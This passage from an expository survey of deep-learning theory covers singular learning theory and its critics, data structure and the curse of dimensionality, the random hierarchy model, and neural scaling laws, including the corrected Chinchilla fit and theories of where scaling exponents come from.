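This answers the claim that every new problem needs a specially designed learner. But Teney's results on tabular data suggest that no single preference suits every real problem equally well. Low complexity alone also leaves many possibilities. Up to 2^1000 labellings have descriptions of 1,000 bits, and a learner can find the right one from limited data only if its bias favours the kinds of regularity that the data contain.

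## Singular learning theory

If the volume a function occupies in parameter space affects whether a network learns it, a theory of that volume might help explain generalisation. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe, with his students and collaborators, has developed such a theory over more than twenty years, called singular learning theory. It describes how fast the volume of parameter settings below a loss threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered, and derives from this how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against complexity. Nobody disputes Watanabe's theorems, but researchers disagree about how well they explain networks trained by gradient descent.

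### Singular models

In this theory, a model assigns each parameter setting a probability distribution over outputs, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outputs. Textbook statistics usually assumes that the model is regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the distribution changes when the parameters move slightly, is positive definite. A model that fails either condition is singular.

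In a regular model, the expected loss near the best parameters is roughly quadratic, and the Bayesian posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate. Neural networks are singular, since rescaling two layers of rectified units can leave the function unchanged. A small example is a network with output x·y·u, where u is the input and x and y are the weights. If the true output is zero plus noise, every setting with x = 0 or y = 0 is optimal, and the expected loss above its minimum, suitably scaled, is x²y². The optimal settings form two lines that cross at the origin, where all second derivatives of the loss are zero, so a quadratic approximation there gives no information about the loss's shape. By comparison, the regular model x·u₁ + y·u₂, with two independent inputs, has the loss x² + y² and a single best setting.

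In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet told Filan that symmetries found everywhere in parameter space would be a boring technicality. The theory is interesting because different solutions have different kinds of degeneracy, meaning ways to change the parameters without changing the function. For example, if the small network's true output were u instead of zero, the perfect settings would form the smooth curve xy = 1, with no crossing.

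### Measuring the region of low loss

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant.

For the loss x² + y², the region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

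For the loss x²y², restrict both weights to the range from −1 to 1 and write δ = √ε. The region consists of the points where |xy| ≤ δ. In the quarter where both weights are positive, every y is allowed if x is below δ, which gives an area of δ. For larger x, y can go up to δ/x, and integrating δ/x from δ to 1 gives another δ · ln(1/δ). The four quarters together have the area

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

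so λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the neighbourhood of the crossing.

| Tolerance ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a good setting when a small tolerance is halved. Halving the tolerance halves the area of the disc, which takes one more bit, while x²y² takes only about half a bit more.

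The same measurement works for any analytic loss, one that equals its power series near each point. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of variables can turn such a function into a product of powers. Watanabe calculates λ from the exponents and from how the change of variables stretches volume. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, but λ can be much smaller in a singular model.

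A smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. Rescaling a network's layers, which Dinh and colleagues used to make flat minima sharp, therefore does not affect λ.

### Free energy

A Bayesian learner gives each parameter setting θ a posterior weight of φ(θ) · e^(−n·Lₙ(θ)), where φ is the prior and Lₙ(θ) is the average loss on n training examples. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight in it, so regions with low free energy are probable. For large n, Watanabe's formula for the free energy around a solution θ* is

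F ≈ n · Lₙ(θ*) + λ · ln n

with smaller terms left out. The logarithm follows from the volume law. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much less than 1/n keep almost all their weight, and those far above 1/n lose almost all of it. The total weight is therefore roughly proportional to V(1/n), or n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ · ln n.

With λ = d/2, this is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to choose between models. It gives absurd results for large networks. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the complexity term is 500,000 × 10.8, or about 5.4 million. Guessing all the CIFAR-10 labels gives a total loss of only 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000, so any such network would score worse than guessing, however well it fitted the data. A network with λ = 1,000 would have a complexity term of only about 10,800.

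The learning coefficient λ also determines the test error of a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* cites Watanabe's result that if the model can represent the truth, the expected excess test loss approaches λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. For λ = 1,000 and n = 50,000, λ/n is 0.02.

### Sudden changes as data accumulate

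The first term of the free energy grows in proportion to n, while the second grows only as ln n. As a learner gets more data, it therefore shifts from favouring simple solutions to favouring accurate ones, even if they are complex.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but a learning coefficient (λ) of 20 instead of 10. With n training examples, their free energies are equal when 0.01 · n = 10 · ln n, at about n = 9,100. At 8,000 examples, A is about 19,000 times as probable as B. At 10,000, B is about 2,700 times as probable as A. Researchers call this switch a phase transition, by analogy with physics. If two solutions have the same loss, their relative probability depends only on λ, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. A difference of 1 in λ then makes the simpler solution, the one with the lower λ, about n times as probable as the other.

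The calculation ignores the smaller terms, which are usually impossible to compute. Murfet concedes that these terms could prevent such transitions in real systems, even small ones. The theorem also concerns a posterior that changes as examples are added, whereas gradient descent moves one network through parameter space. He says that the step from one process to the other has no theoretical justification and is a prediction to test by experiment.

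### Estimating the coefficient

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that training rarely reaches a global minimum of the loss. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient, which applies the volume law only near one minimum θ*. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(θ) − Lₙ(θ*)), with β = 1/ln n

where the average is over random settings θ near the trained network, drawn with probability proportional to

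exp( −nβ · Lₙ(θ) − (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖² )

The last term keeps the samples close to θ*. To see why the formula works, we can ignore this term and the multiplicity. By the volume law, the volume at excess loss ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting it by e^(−nβε) gives an average excess loss of exactly λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. For 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so if the random changes raise the loss by 0.02 on average, the estimate is about 92.

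The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ordinary gradient steps on small batches, pulls the weights back towards θ* and adds random noise. Each sample takes about as much computation as one training step, but *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* points out that the sampler can need many passes through the data to converge. The strength of the pull is also difficult to set. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), it should be weak enough for the samples to fill the region around the minimum but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring minima. Since the pull depends on ordinary distance between weights, rescaling the layers can change the estimate, even though it cannot change λ.

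Exact values of λ, against which estimates can be checked, are known for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which theorists have a formula for λ. For nonlinear networks, theorists mostly have bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives new bounds for the singular points that an earlier formula did not cover, after that formula had differed widely from some known values.

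Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. These results fit the idea that λ measures a useful kind of simplicity. But those settings also change other properties of the network, as they did in the experiments on flat minima.

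### Toy models and small transformers

In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues tested the predicted transitions on a network small enough to analyse by hand. It compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two, then reconstructs them. Its weights form six arrows in a plane. They found solutions in which some of the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon and the others have almost no length. As the number of examples grew, the Bayesian posterior moved from polygons with high loss and low λ to polygons with lower loss and higher λ. Gradient descent passed through the same kinds of polygon during training, in the same general direction. This is the best evidence that the Bayesian picture is relevant to training, but the network has fewer than twenty parameters.

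In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for similar stages in a transformer with about three million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They tracked the estimated coefficient throughout training and marked a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off or reversed. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned longer common phrases, and later developed the attention heads that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Most of these changes were hard to see in the loss curve. Carroll, a co-author, stresses that finding the stages this way requires no prior knowledge of the model or its data. The estimate fell during one stage, so training does not always move from simpler solutions to more complex ones.

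In 2025 Carroll and colleagues used the trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why some transformers lose a general ability. They trained transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples given in the input. When the training problems were moderately varied, the models first behaved like ridge regression, which works on new problems, and then specialised in the problems they had been trained on. The specialised solution had a lower training loss and a higher estimated coefficient. A learner that reaches a lower loss by becoming more complex can therefore get worse at problems outside its training set.

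### Compressibility and larger models

Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so researchers have to check their estimates of it indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates with how far they could compress the models. They first proved that n examples can be described by sending a set of parameters and then the data, using a code only about λ · ln n longer than an ideal code that knows the source. The theorem assumes independent examples, a source that the model can represent exactly, and probabilities that never fall below a fixed minimum.

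To connect this with practical compression, they considered rounding every parameter to a grid. If a grid cell has the same volume as the region of tolerable loss, each of the d parameters needs about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits. This step is informal, because a cell can have the right volume without fitting inside the region.

Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights at many points in training and recorded the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Networks with higher estimates needed finer grids, and straight-line fits had an R² of 0.98, though the fits left out some checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and would correlate even if they had little to do with each other. The volume law also describes very small increases in loss, whereas an increase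 of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 39%. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

Researchers have since applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores the outputs of other models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists three gaps in such measurements. Researchers had no independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with, and no standard for how far the samples should move from the trained weights. They also had not separated the estimate from the Fisher information, which is already a common measure of how much each parameter matters.

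### Deep learning as cheap Solomonoff induction

Some researchers hope to connect these ideas with the Solomonoff prior, which the ideal predictor uses to weight programs by length. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses an argument from a talk by Lucius, who says it involves a lot of hand-waving.

The argument begins with elementary mathematics. A program is chosen uniformly at random from all programs of some large fixed length. If a hypothesis needs only k bits and the computer ignores the rest, the program implements it with probability 2^(−k), as with the coin flips that define the Solomonoff prior.

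Lucius then assumes that a network's parameters act as a program and that the network roughly imitates a universal computer with limited running time. A network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, while Solomonoff's predictor includes programs that run for any length of time.

He infers from this that simple functions occupy exponentially more of the parameter space. Theory and experiment support this only in part, since some functions with short programs, such as parity, are very improbable in random networks. Madhow and Wang's embedding guarantees a minimum volume only for functions that small networks can compute. The volume law shows that λ controls how volume shrinks around a solution, but it does not establish whether solutions with short programs have a small λ.

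The weakest step is the claim that gradient descent picks solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. Kaarel's counterexample is the task of learning the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. With 50 binary inputs there are 2⁵⁰ subsets, but 60 random examples almost always leave only the right one, and linear algebra finds it quickly. A learner that preferred short programs would also need few examples. Gradient descent has great difficulty because even a nearly correct subset gives the right parity on only half of all inputs, the same as guessing, so there is no gradual improvement to follow.

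Dmitry concludes that training favours efficient solutions only among those a network can reach by small changes from what it has already learned. Lucius agrees that this matters a great deal and describes the slides as a simplified story. The argument is a reasonable research programme, but agent theorists cannot use it to show that Solomonoff's error bound holds for a trained network.

### Skalse's criticism

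Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, denies that the theory explains generalisation. He objects that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function, and that the theorems concern unlimited data, where generalisation is unsurprising. He does not share the common complaint that the theory describes Bayesian learning while real networks use gradient descent, because he thinks experiments show that the two behave similarly.

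To support the first objection, he uses a learner with 15 parameters that computes

f(u) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃u + θ₄θ₅θ₆u² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀u³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅u⁴

The only training example is u = 1 with output 1. Both f(u) = 1 and f(u) = u⁴ fit it. Skalse claims that u⁴ has the lower coefficient λ, but this seems to be a mistake. Each of the five products contributes ½ to λ, whether it has to equal 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both functions, and the logarithmic factor slightly favours the constant function.

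A different example repairs the argument. Let f(u) = u⁴ + a³(1 − u⁴), with one parameter a. The function fits the training example for every a, and equals u⁴ at a = 0 and the constant 1 at a = 1. Near a = 0 the loss relative to u⁴ is proportional to a⁶, so λ = 1/6. Near a = 1 the loss relative to the constant is quadratic, so λ = ½. The range of a that puts a³ within 0.01 of 0 is about 65 times as wide as the range that puts it within 0.01 of 1. This learner therefore favours the more complicated function, as Skalse says a singular model can.

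Murfet had doubted the original example too, but in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* he accepted that such learners exist. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, not the length of a program. He added that the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterised models can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks, among all singular models, do so on natural data. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism.

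The remaining dispute was over how much progress the theory represents. Murfet argues that it reduces the unsolved question to why networks have a low λ on natural data. Foré adds that λ depends on the model, the prior and the data, so the theory does take the relation between parameters and functions into account. The reduction is real, but someone still has to calculate or measure λ for each architecture and dataset. One commenter sketched how a calculation might go. If a network of width three generated the data, a network of width four has a spare unit and so more ways to represent the solution, which lowers its λ. This assumes that small networks describe the world well.

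The objection about unlimited data is harder to answer. Skalse points out that, given enough examples, classical theory already guarantees good generalisation for any learner with finite VC dimension that minimises training error. For large networks, this guarantee needs an enormous number of examples. λ/n may be a far better estimate, but Watanabe's theorem does not determine how large n must be before it applies. The small network with loss x²y² shows how slow the approach to the limit can be. In the limit, nearly all the low-loss area lies close to the crossing, where the network is most degenerate. At ε = 10^(−6), a square reaching 0.1 in each direction from the crossing contains only 42% of the low-loss area. For the share to reach 90%, ε must be about 10^(−39), which corresponds to roughly 10³⁹ examples.

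### Vaintrob's criticism

Dmitry Vaintrob expands on this problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity. Real networks have many parameters, and in the worst case the formula might become accurate only when the number of examples is exponential in the number of parameters.

He also argues that exact singularities are fragile. If we add 0.000001 · (x² + y²) to the loss x²y², the limiting value of λ jumps from ½ to 1, the same as for a regular model, because the new term dominates very close to the origin. But the low-loss area at a tolerance of 0.0001 hardly changes, so an experimenter with 10,000 examples would still see behaviour close to that of the original loss.

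Vaintrob's first example from machine learning is modular addition, the arithmetic task used to study grokking. A mean-field analysis predicts the free energy of a Bayesian network on this task, and experimental results match the prediction. The leading term of this free energy is a numerical integral that comes from the combined randomness of many units. It therefore differs from λ, which comes from the shape of the loss near a singularity and is always a rational number.

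Vaintrob's other example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The theory gives a clear prediction if some singular values of the original matrix are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, most of them decline gradually, roughly like i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the thousandth singular value is about 6% of the first, and there is no clear gap below which the values could be treated as zero. Vaintrob reports that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, but he leaves out much of the calculation.

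Murfet's answer to Skalse applies here too. He regards the accuracy of the large-n formula as an empirical question, and says the formula worked surprisingly well with few examples in the polygon toy model. Whether it works for large language models is still open.

Vaintrob values the experiments but objects mainly to their interpretation. With Nina Panickssery, he found that the estimated coefficient tracks the description length of the algorithms that networks learn for modular addition, both when they memorise and when they generalise. He would treat λ̂ as a thermodynamic quantity, like heat capacity, that researchers can measure at a given number of examples whether or not a singularity explains its value. On this reading, the estimates can still help researchers compare trained networks, but Watanabe's limiting formulas do not predict how a new network will generalise.

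## Structure in the data, and laws of scale

A learner's inductive bias helps only if it suits the data, but most theories of deep learning concentrate on the bias. Some researchers therefore start from the data and ask which regularities make images and text learnable, and how quickly error should fall as the training set grows.

### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a learner knows only that the target function is weakly smooth, meaning that its output never changes faster than some fixed rate as the input changes. The learner can predict the output at a new point from the nearest training example, with an error at most proportional to the distance between the two. It takes about (1/s)^d examples to have one within a distance of about s of every point in a d-dimensional unit cube, so n examples leave gaps of about n^(−1/d). Favero explains that under this smoothness assumption alone,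 the error can fall as slowly as n^(−1/d).

Halving the error then takes 2^d times as much data. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. For d = 10, the factor is 1,024. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and the factor is about 10^925. Networks learn to classify these images from 50,000 examples, so the correct labels cannot be just any smooth function of the pixels.

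Stronger smoothness helps, but not enough. If the target has m well-behaved derivatives, the error falls like n^(−m/d). For the error to fall like 1/√n on CIFAR-10, the target would need 1,536 such derivatives, which Favero considers implausible.

Data may also have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Photographs of a cup on a turntable contain thousands of pixels but vary only with the cup's angle. The rate then depends on the manifold's dimension. One estimate for ImageNet is about 50, which is still large, since 2^50 is about 10^15. Ordinary kernel methods can also exploit smoothness and low dimension, so neither property explains why deep networks often do much better.

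Locality is more powerful. If the target is a sum of functions of small patches of an image, each containing nine numbers, halving the error takes 512 times as much data, however large the image is. But such a sum cannot represent nonlinear dependencies between distant parts, such as whether two eyes and a mouth are arranged as a face.

Symmetry usually brings a smaller gain. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after the image shifts a few pixels to the left. A kernel method that builds in this invariance can need fewer examples, by a factor of up to the number of possible shifts, which is about 1,000 for a 32 × 32 image. Favero notes that the gain can be exponential for shifts that vary across the image, which approximate smooth deformations.

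Hierarchical composition can handle long-range dependencies. Consider a function of the form

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄))

A function of four inputs can be built from parts that each take only two. Deep networks can represent large functions of this kind with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones, but that does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right parameters from a reasonable amount of data.

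### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial tasks for studying how much data gradient descent needs. Each example starts as one of n_c class labels. A rule replaces the label with one of m possible strings of s high-level symbols. Further rules replace each of those symbols with one of m possible strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The network sees only the label and the bottom row, which has s^L symbols.

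The alternatives for one symbol are synonyms, because swapping them never changes the label. The experimenters draw the rules at random once for each task, ensuring that no string stands for two symbols.

Take s = 2 and L = 3, with eight classes, eight symbols at each level and eight synonyms for each symbol. An input then has eight symbols, and there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The predicted number of training examples needed is

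P* = n_c · m^L = 8 × 8³ = 4,096

One more level would double the input length and raise the number of possible inputs to about 2.8 × 10^14, but P* would rise only to 32,768.

The prediction comes from comparing a signal with sampling noise. Because the rules are random, a pair of bottom symbols in a given position is more common in some classes than in others. Within each class, synonymous pairs are equally common in that position, so a network can recognise synonyms by their frequencies. The signal is the relative difference in frequency between classes, which is about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2) with v symbols at each level. Among P training examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) belong to a given class and have a given pair in a given position, so the noise, which is the relative error in counting them, is about (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2). The signal and noise are equal when P = n_c · m^L. In the example, both are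 about 35% at 4,096 examples.

In the experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. Close to P* examples were enough for convolutional networks one layer deeper than the hierarchy, whatever the number of symbols v. Their hidden layers stopped responding to exchanges of synonyms at about the same number of examples. Networks with a single hidden layer needed to train on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime, where features barely change, also suffered from the curse of dimensionality.

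The hierarchy alone does not make the task learnable. When the experimenters chose rules that made every pair equally common in all classes, deep networks trained on more than 90% of the possible inputs often did little better than guessing. The simplest task of this kind is parity, which gives gradient descent no partial clue to build on. Parity still has the hierarchical structure that a deep network can represent, because the parity of eight bits can be found by taking the parity of each of four pairs and then the parity of those four results.

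Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated how much data CIFAR-10 should need. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, P* is roughly 1,000 to 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks require. This is weak support, because they chose reasonable values for the numbers of levels and synonyms instead of measuring them, and a fourth level would multiply the estimate by 5 to 15. A clustering method could identify the synonyms with √n_c times fewer examples, about 1,450 in the case above, so P* is not a lower limit on what any learner needs. It is unknown whether ordinary training can do as well.

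### The statistics of real images

The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) begin with photographs instead of an artificial grammar. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, they argue that classical learning theory gives no useful guarantee for deep networks because it allows the data to come from any distribution, including ones that make learning hard, whereas real images come from a very particular kind of distribution.

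Natural images are roughly scale invariant, which means that their statistics are similar at different resolutions. In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much contrast the pictures had at each spatial frequency k, from broad patches of light and shade to fine detail. The power fell roughly like 1/k², with a small correction to the exponent. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power of each pattern to about a quarter. But because images are two-dimensional, each band that spans a doubling of frequency contains four times as many patterns as the band below it, so every band contributes about the same amount of contrast.

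In images, brightness tends to change slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge. Images also contain correlations that can't be detected by comparing pixels two at a time. Suppose three pixels are each black or white at random, except that the number of white ones is always even. Any two look independent, but together they determine the third. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks must be learning such higher-order correlations to tell cats from dogs.

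A referee objected that one can redescribe any helpful feature of the data as a restriction on the functions that the network can effectively learn. That is true, but the redescription doesn't explain why the restriction helps. For example, a preference for functions of small norm works on images because brightness usually varies smoothly. Batterman and Woodward's account is about image classification, and the features they list do not by themselves determine how many examples a network needs. The random hierarchy model gives a number, but only for artificial data.

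### The Chinchilla formula

Large networks follow surprisingly simple laws on real data. Joel Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 reported that test loss falls as a power law when the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computation increases. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

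L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the average loss per token in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The DeepMind team used the results to design Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same training computation, it outperformed the team's earlier model Gopher, which is four times as large.

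Their published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a graph in the paper and could not reproduce this fit. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. They also pointed out that error bars as narrow as the original ones would have required over 600,000 training runs. The table applies both fits to Chinchilla, using the corrected constants to four digits.

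| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that would remain, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best model for the same computation | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

The two versions give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but different estimates of how much more data would help and how large the model should have been. DeepMind had also estimated the best size by other methods, so the model it built is close to the corrected optimum. A formula can therefore predict the loss accurately within the range of the experiments even when its separate terms are uncertain.

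The data exponent also allows a comparison with Solomonoff's predictor. For this kind of loss, his theorem limits the predictor's total excess over the true source to about K(μ) · ln 2 nats, however long the sequence. Under the corrected formula, a network with unlimited parameters has an excess of B/D^b after D tokens. Summed over successive tokens, this comes to about B · D^(1−b)/(1 − b), which grows without limit and reaches about 1.7 × 10^11 nats after 1.4 trillion tokens. Solomonoff's predictor could have that much total excess only on a source whose shortest program takes at least about 30 gigabytes. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes separate training runs and nobody knows whether the power law continues for ever.

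### Where the exponents come from

One theory derives the exponents from the dimension of the data manifold. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that a network with N parameters divides a d-dimensional manifold into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide, and fits a linear approximation in each. The error of the approximation is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the loss falls like N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.35 would imply a dimension of about 11. At d = 50, the estimate for ImageNet, the exponent would be 0.08.

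Kernel theory predicts that loss falls as a power law in the number of examples if the strengths of the patterns in the target also follow a power law. If pattern i contributes i^(−1.3) to the loss and n examples are enough to learn the first n patterns, the remaining loss falls like n^(−0.3). Theorists can calculate these exponents accurately, but only for networks with fixed features.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn many discrete skills, or "quanta", in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−1−c), the loss remaining after the network learns K skills is proportional to K^(−c). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, K is proportional to the parameter count N, so loss falls as N^(−a) with a = c. Learning skill K from data requires enough examples of it, which makes K proportional to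 D^(1/(1+c)) for D training examples, so loss falls as D^(−b) with b = c/(1 + c). Each skill may be learned suddenly, but the loss curve is smooth because it averages over many skills.

This theory predicts a relation between the two Chinchilla exponents. With a = 0.35, b should be about 0.26. The original fit of b = 0.28 is close to this prediction, but the corrected value of 0.37 is not. Other researchers have proved versions of the theory for simplified models, so it may still describe some tasks well.

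*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling for networks trained on random walks on graphs, even though these data have no explicit power-law structure. This result makes it harder to infer a particular structure in language from the shape of the loss curve.

The most direct prediction for real text comes from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same comparison of signal and noise as the random hierarchy model. The calculation uses two properties of the text. Correlations between tokens n places apart fall like n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its final value like n^(−γ).

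With P training tokens, the sampling noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance n* where n*^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which gives n* = P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining excess loss is proportional to n*^(−γ), or

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data, and halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

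Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents were consistent with the predictions over most of the range. They also plotted a loss curve for each context length. When they rescaled these curves using β and γ, they fell close to a single line, which is stronger evidence than one matching exponent. The theory assumes that the loss falls faster within the usable context than the context grows, and their measurements for short contexts on TinyStories supported this assumption.

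In these experiments n* reached only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models handle contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The correlations in WikiText do not follow a single power law, so the prediction relies on the part up to about 32 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from trained networks because counting every possible context is infeasible, but several quite different kinds of model gave similar curves. The theory predicts only the exponent for limited data, not the multiplying constant, the effect of model size or the loss itself. Simon and colleagues regard it as progress but conclude that no theory can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

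### Reinforcement learning and abilities

Language-model developers now follow training on text with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and learns from their scores. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so an S-shaped curve suits it better than a power law. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^s)

where C is the computation used, R₀ the initial success rate, R_max the ceiling, C₀ the computation at which half the possible gain has occurred, and s the steepness. With s = 1, a run reaches 90% of its possible gain at nine times C₀. The early part of a run of 100,000 processor-hours let them predict the rest closely. They found that some design choices changed the ceiling, while many others changed only how quickly training approached it. But the ceiling and steepness are fitted constants, and engineers have to start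 training with a given method to estimate them.

Developers can also predict a large model's loss on text before training it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had done this for GPT-4, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation GPT-4 used. Predicting what the model will be able to do is harder, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and the model's probability for the correct digit rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 4.6 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0046.

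The way researchers score a task can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains many reports of abilities appearing abruptly in large models. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and each is right independently with probability p, the score is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

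Loss is still informative about abilities. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models of different sizes scored similarly on several benchmarks when they had the same loss on text. On some tasks the models stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a threshold, which cannot be predicted from the loss curve alone. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published attempts to extrapolate task performance and found that simple scaling laws fitted well in only 39% of cases. Developers can therefore forecast average loss much more reliably than particular abilities.

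### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see scaling laws as part of an emerging "learning mechanics", a theory of training modelled on physics. It would describe how averages over many weights and examples change during training, much as statistical mechanics describes the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

They offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified cases exactly, including deep linear networks and kernel regression. Limits such as infinite width simplify larger networks. Simple empirical laws hold for quantities such as the test loss and the sharpness at the edge of stability. Theorists can also separate the effects of different hyperparameters. Under stochastic gradient descent, for instance, doubling both the learning rate and batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the training path nearly unchanged. For Adam, the learning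 rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

The remaining evidence is that different networks often arrive at similar results. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and models with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise. Internal representations also become more alike as models improve, even between vision and language models. But how alike they appear depends on the measure of similarity, and researchers have not agreed on one.

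The paper sets a demanding standard for a theory of deep learning. The theory should start from the actual training procedure, make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and cover training, internal representations and final weights in one account. It should also be intuitive and useful to engineers, and its limits should be clear. Simon and colleagues hope it will greatly reduce trial-and-error tuning, provide tools for designing datasets and put safety research on firmer foundations. They call predicting scaling exponents from first principles a decisive test for any explanation of scaling laws. By these standards, the existing results are parts of a theory, and the paper's title predicts a complete one that does not yet exist.

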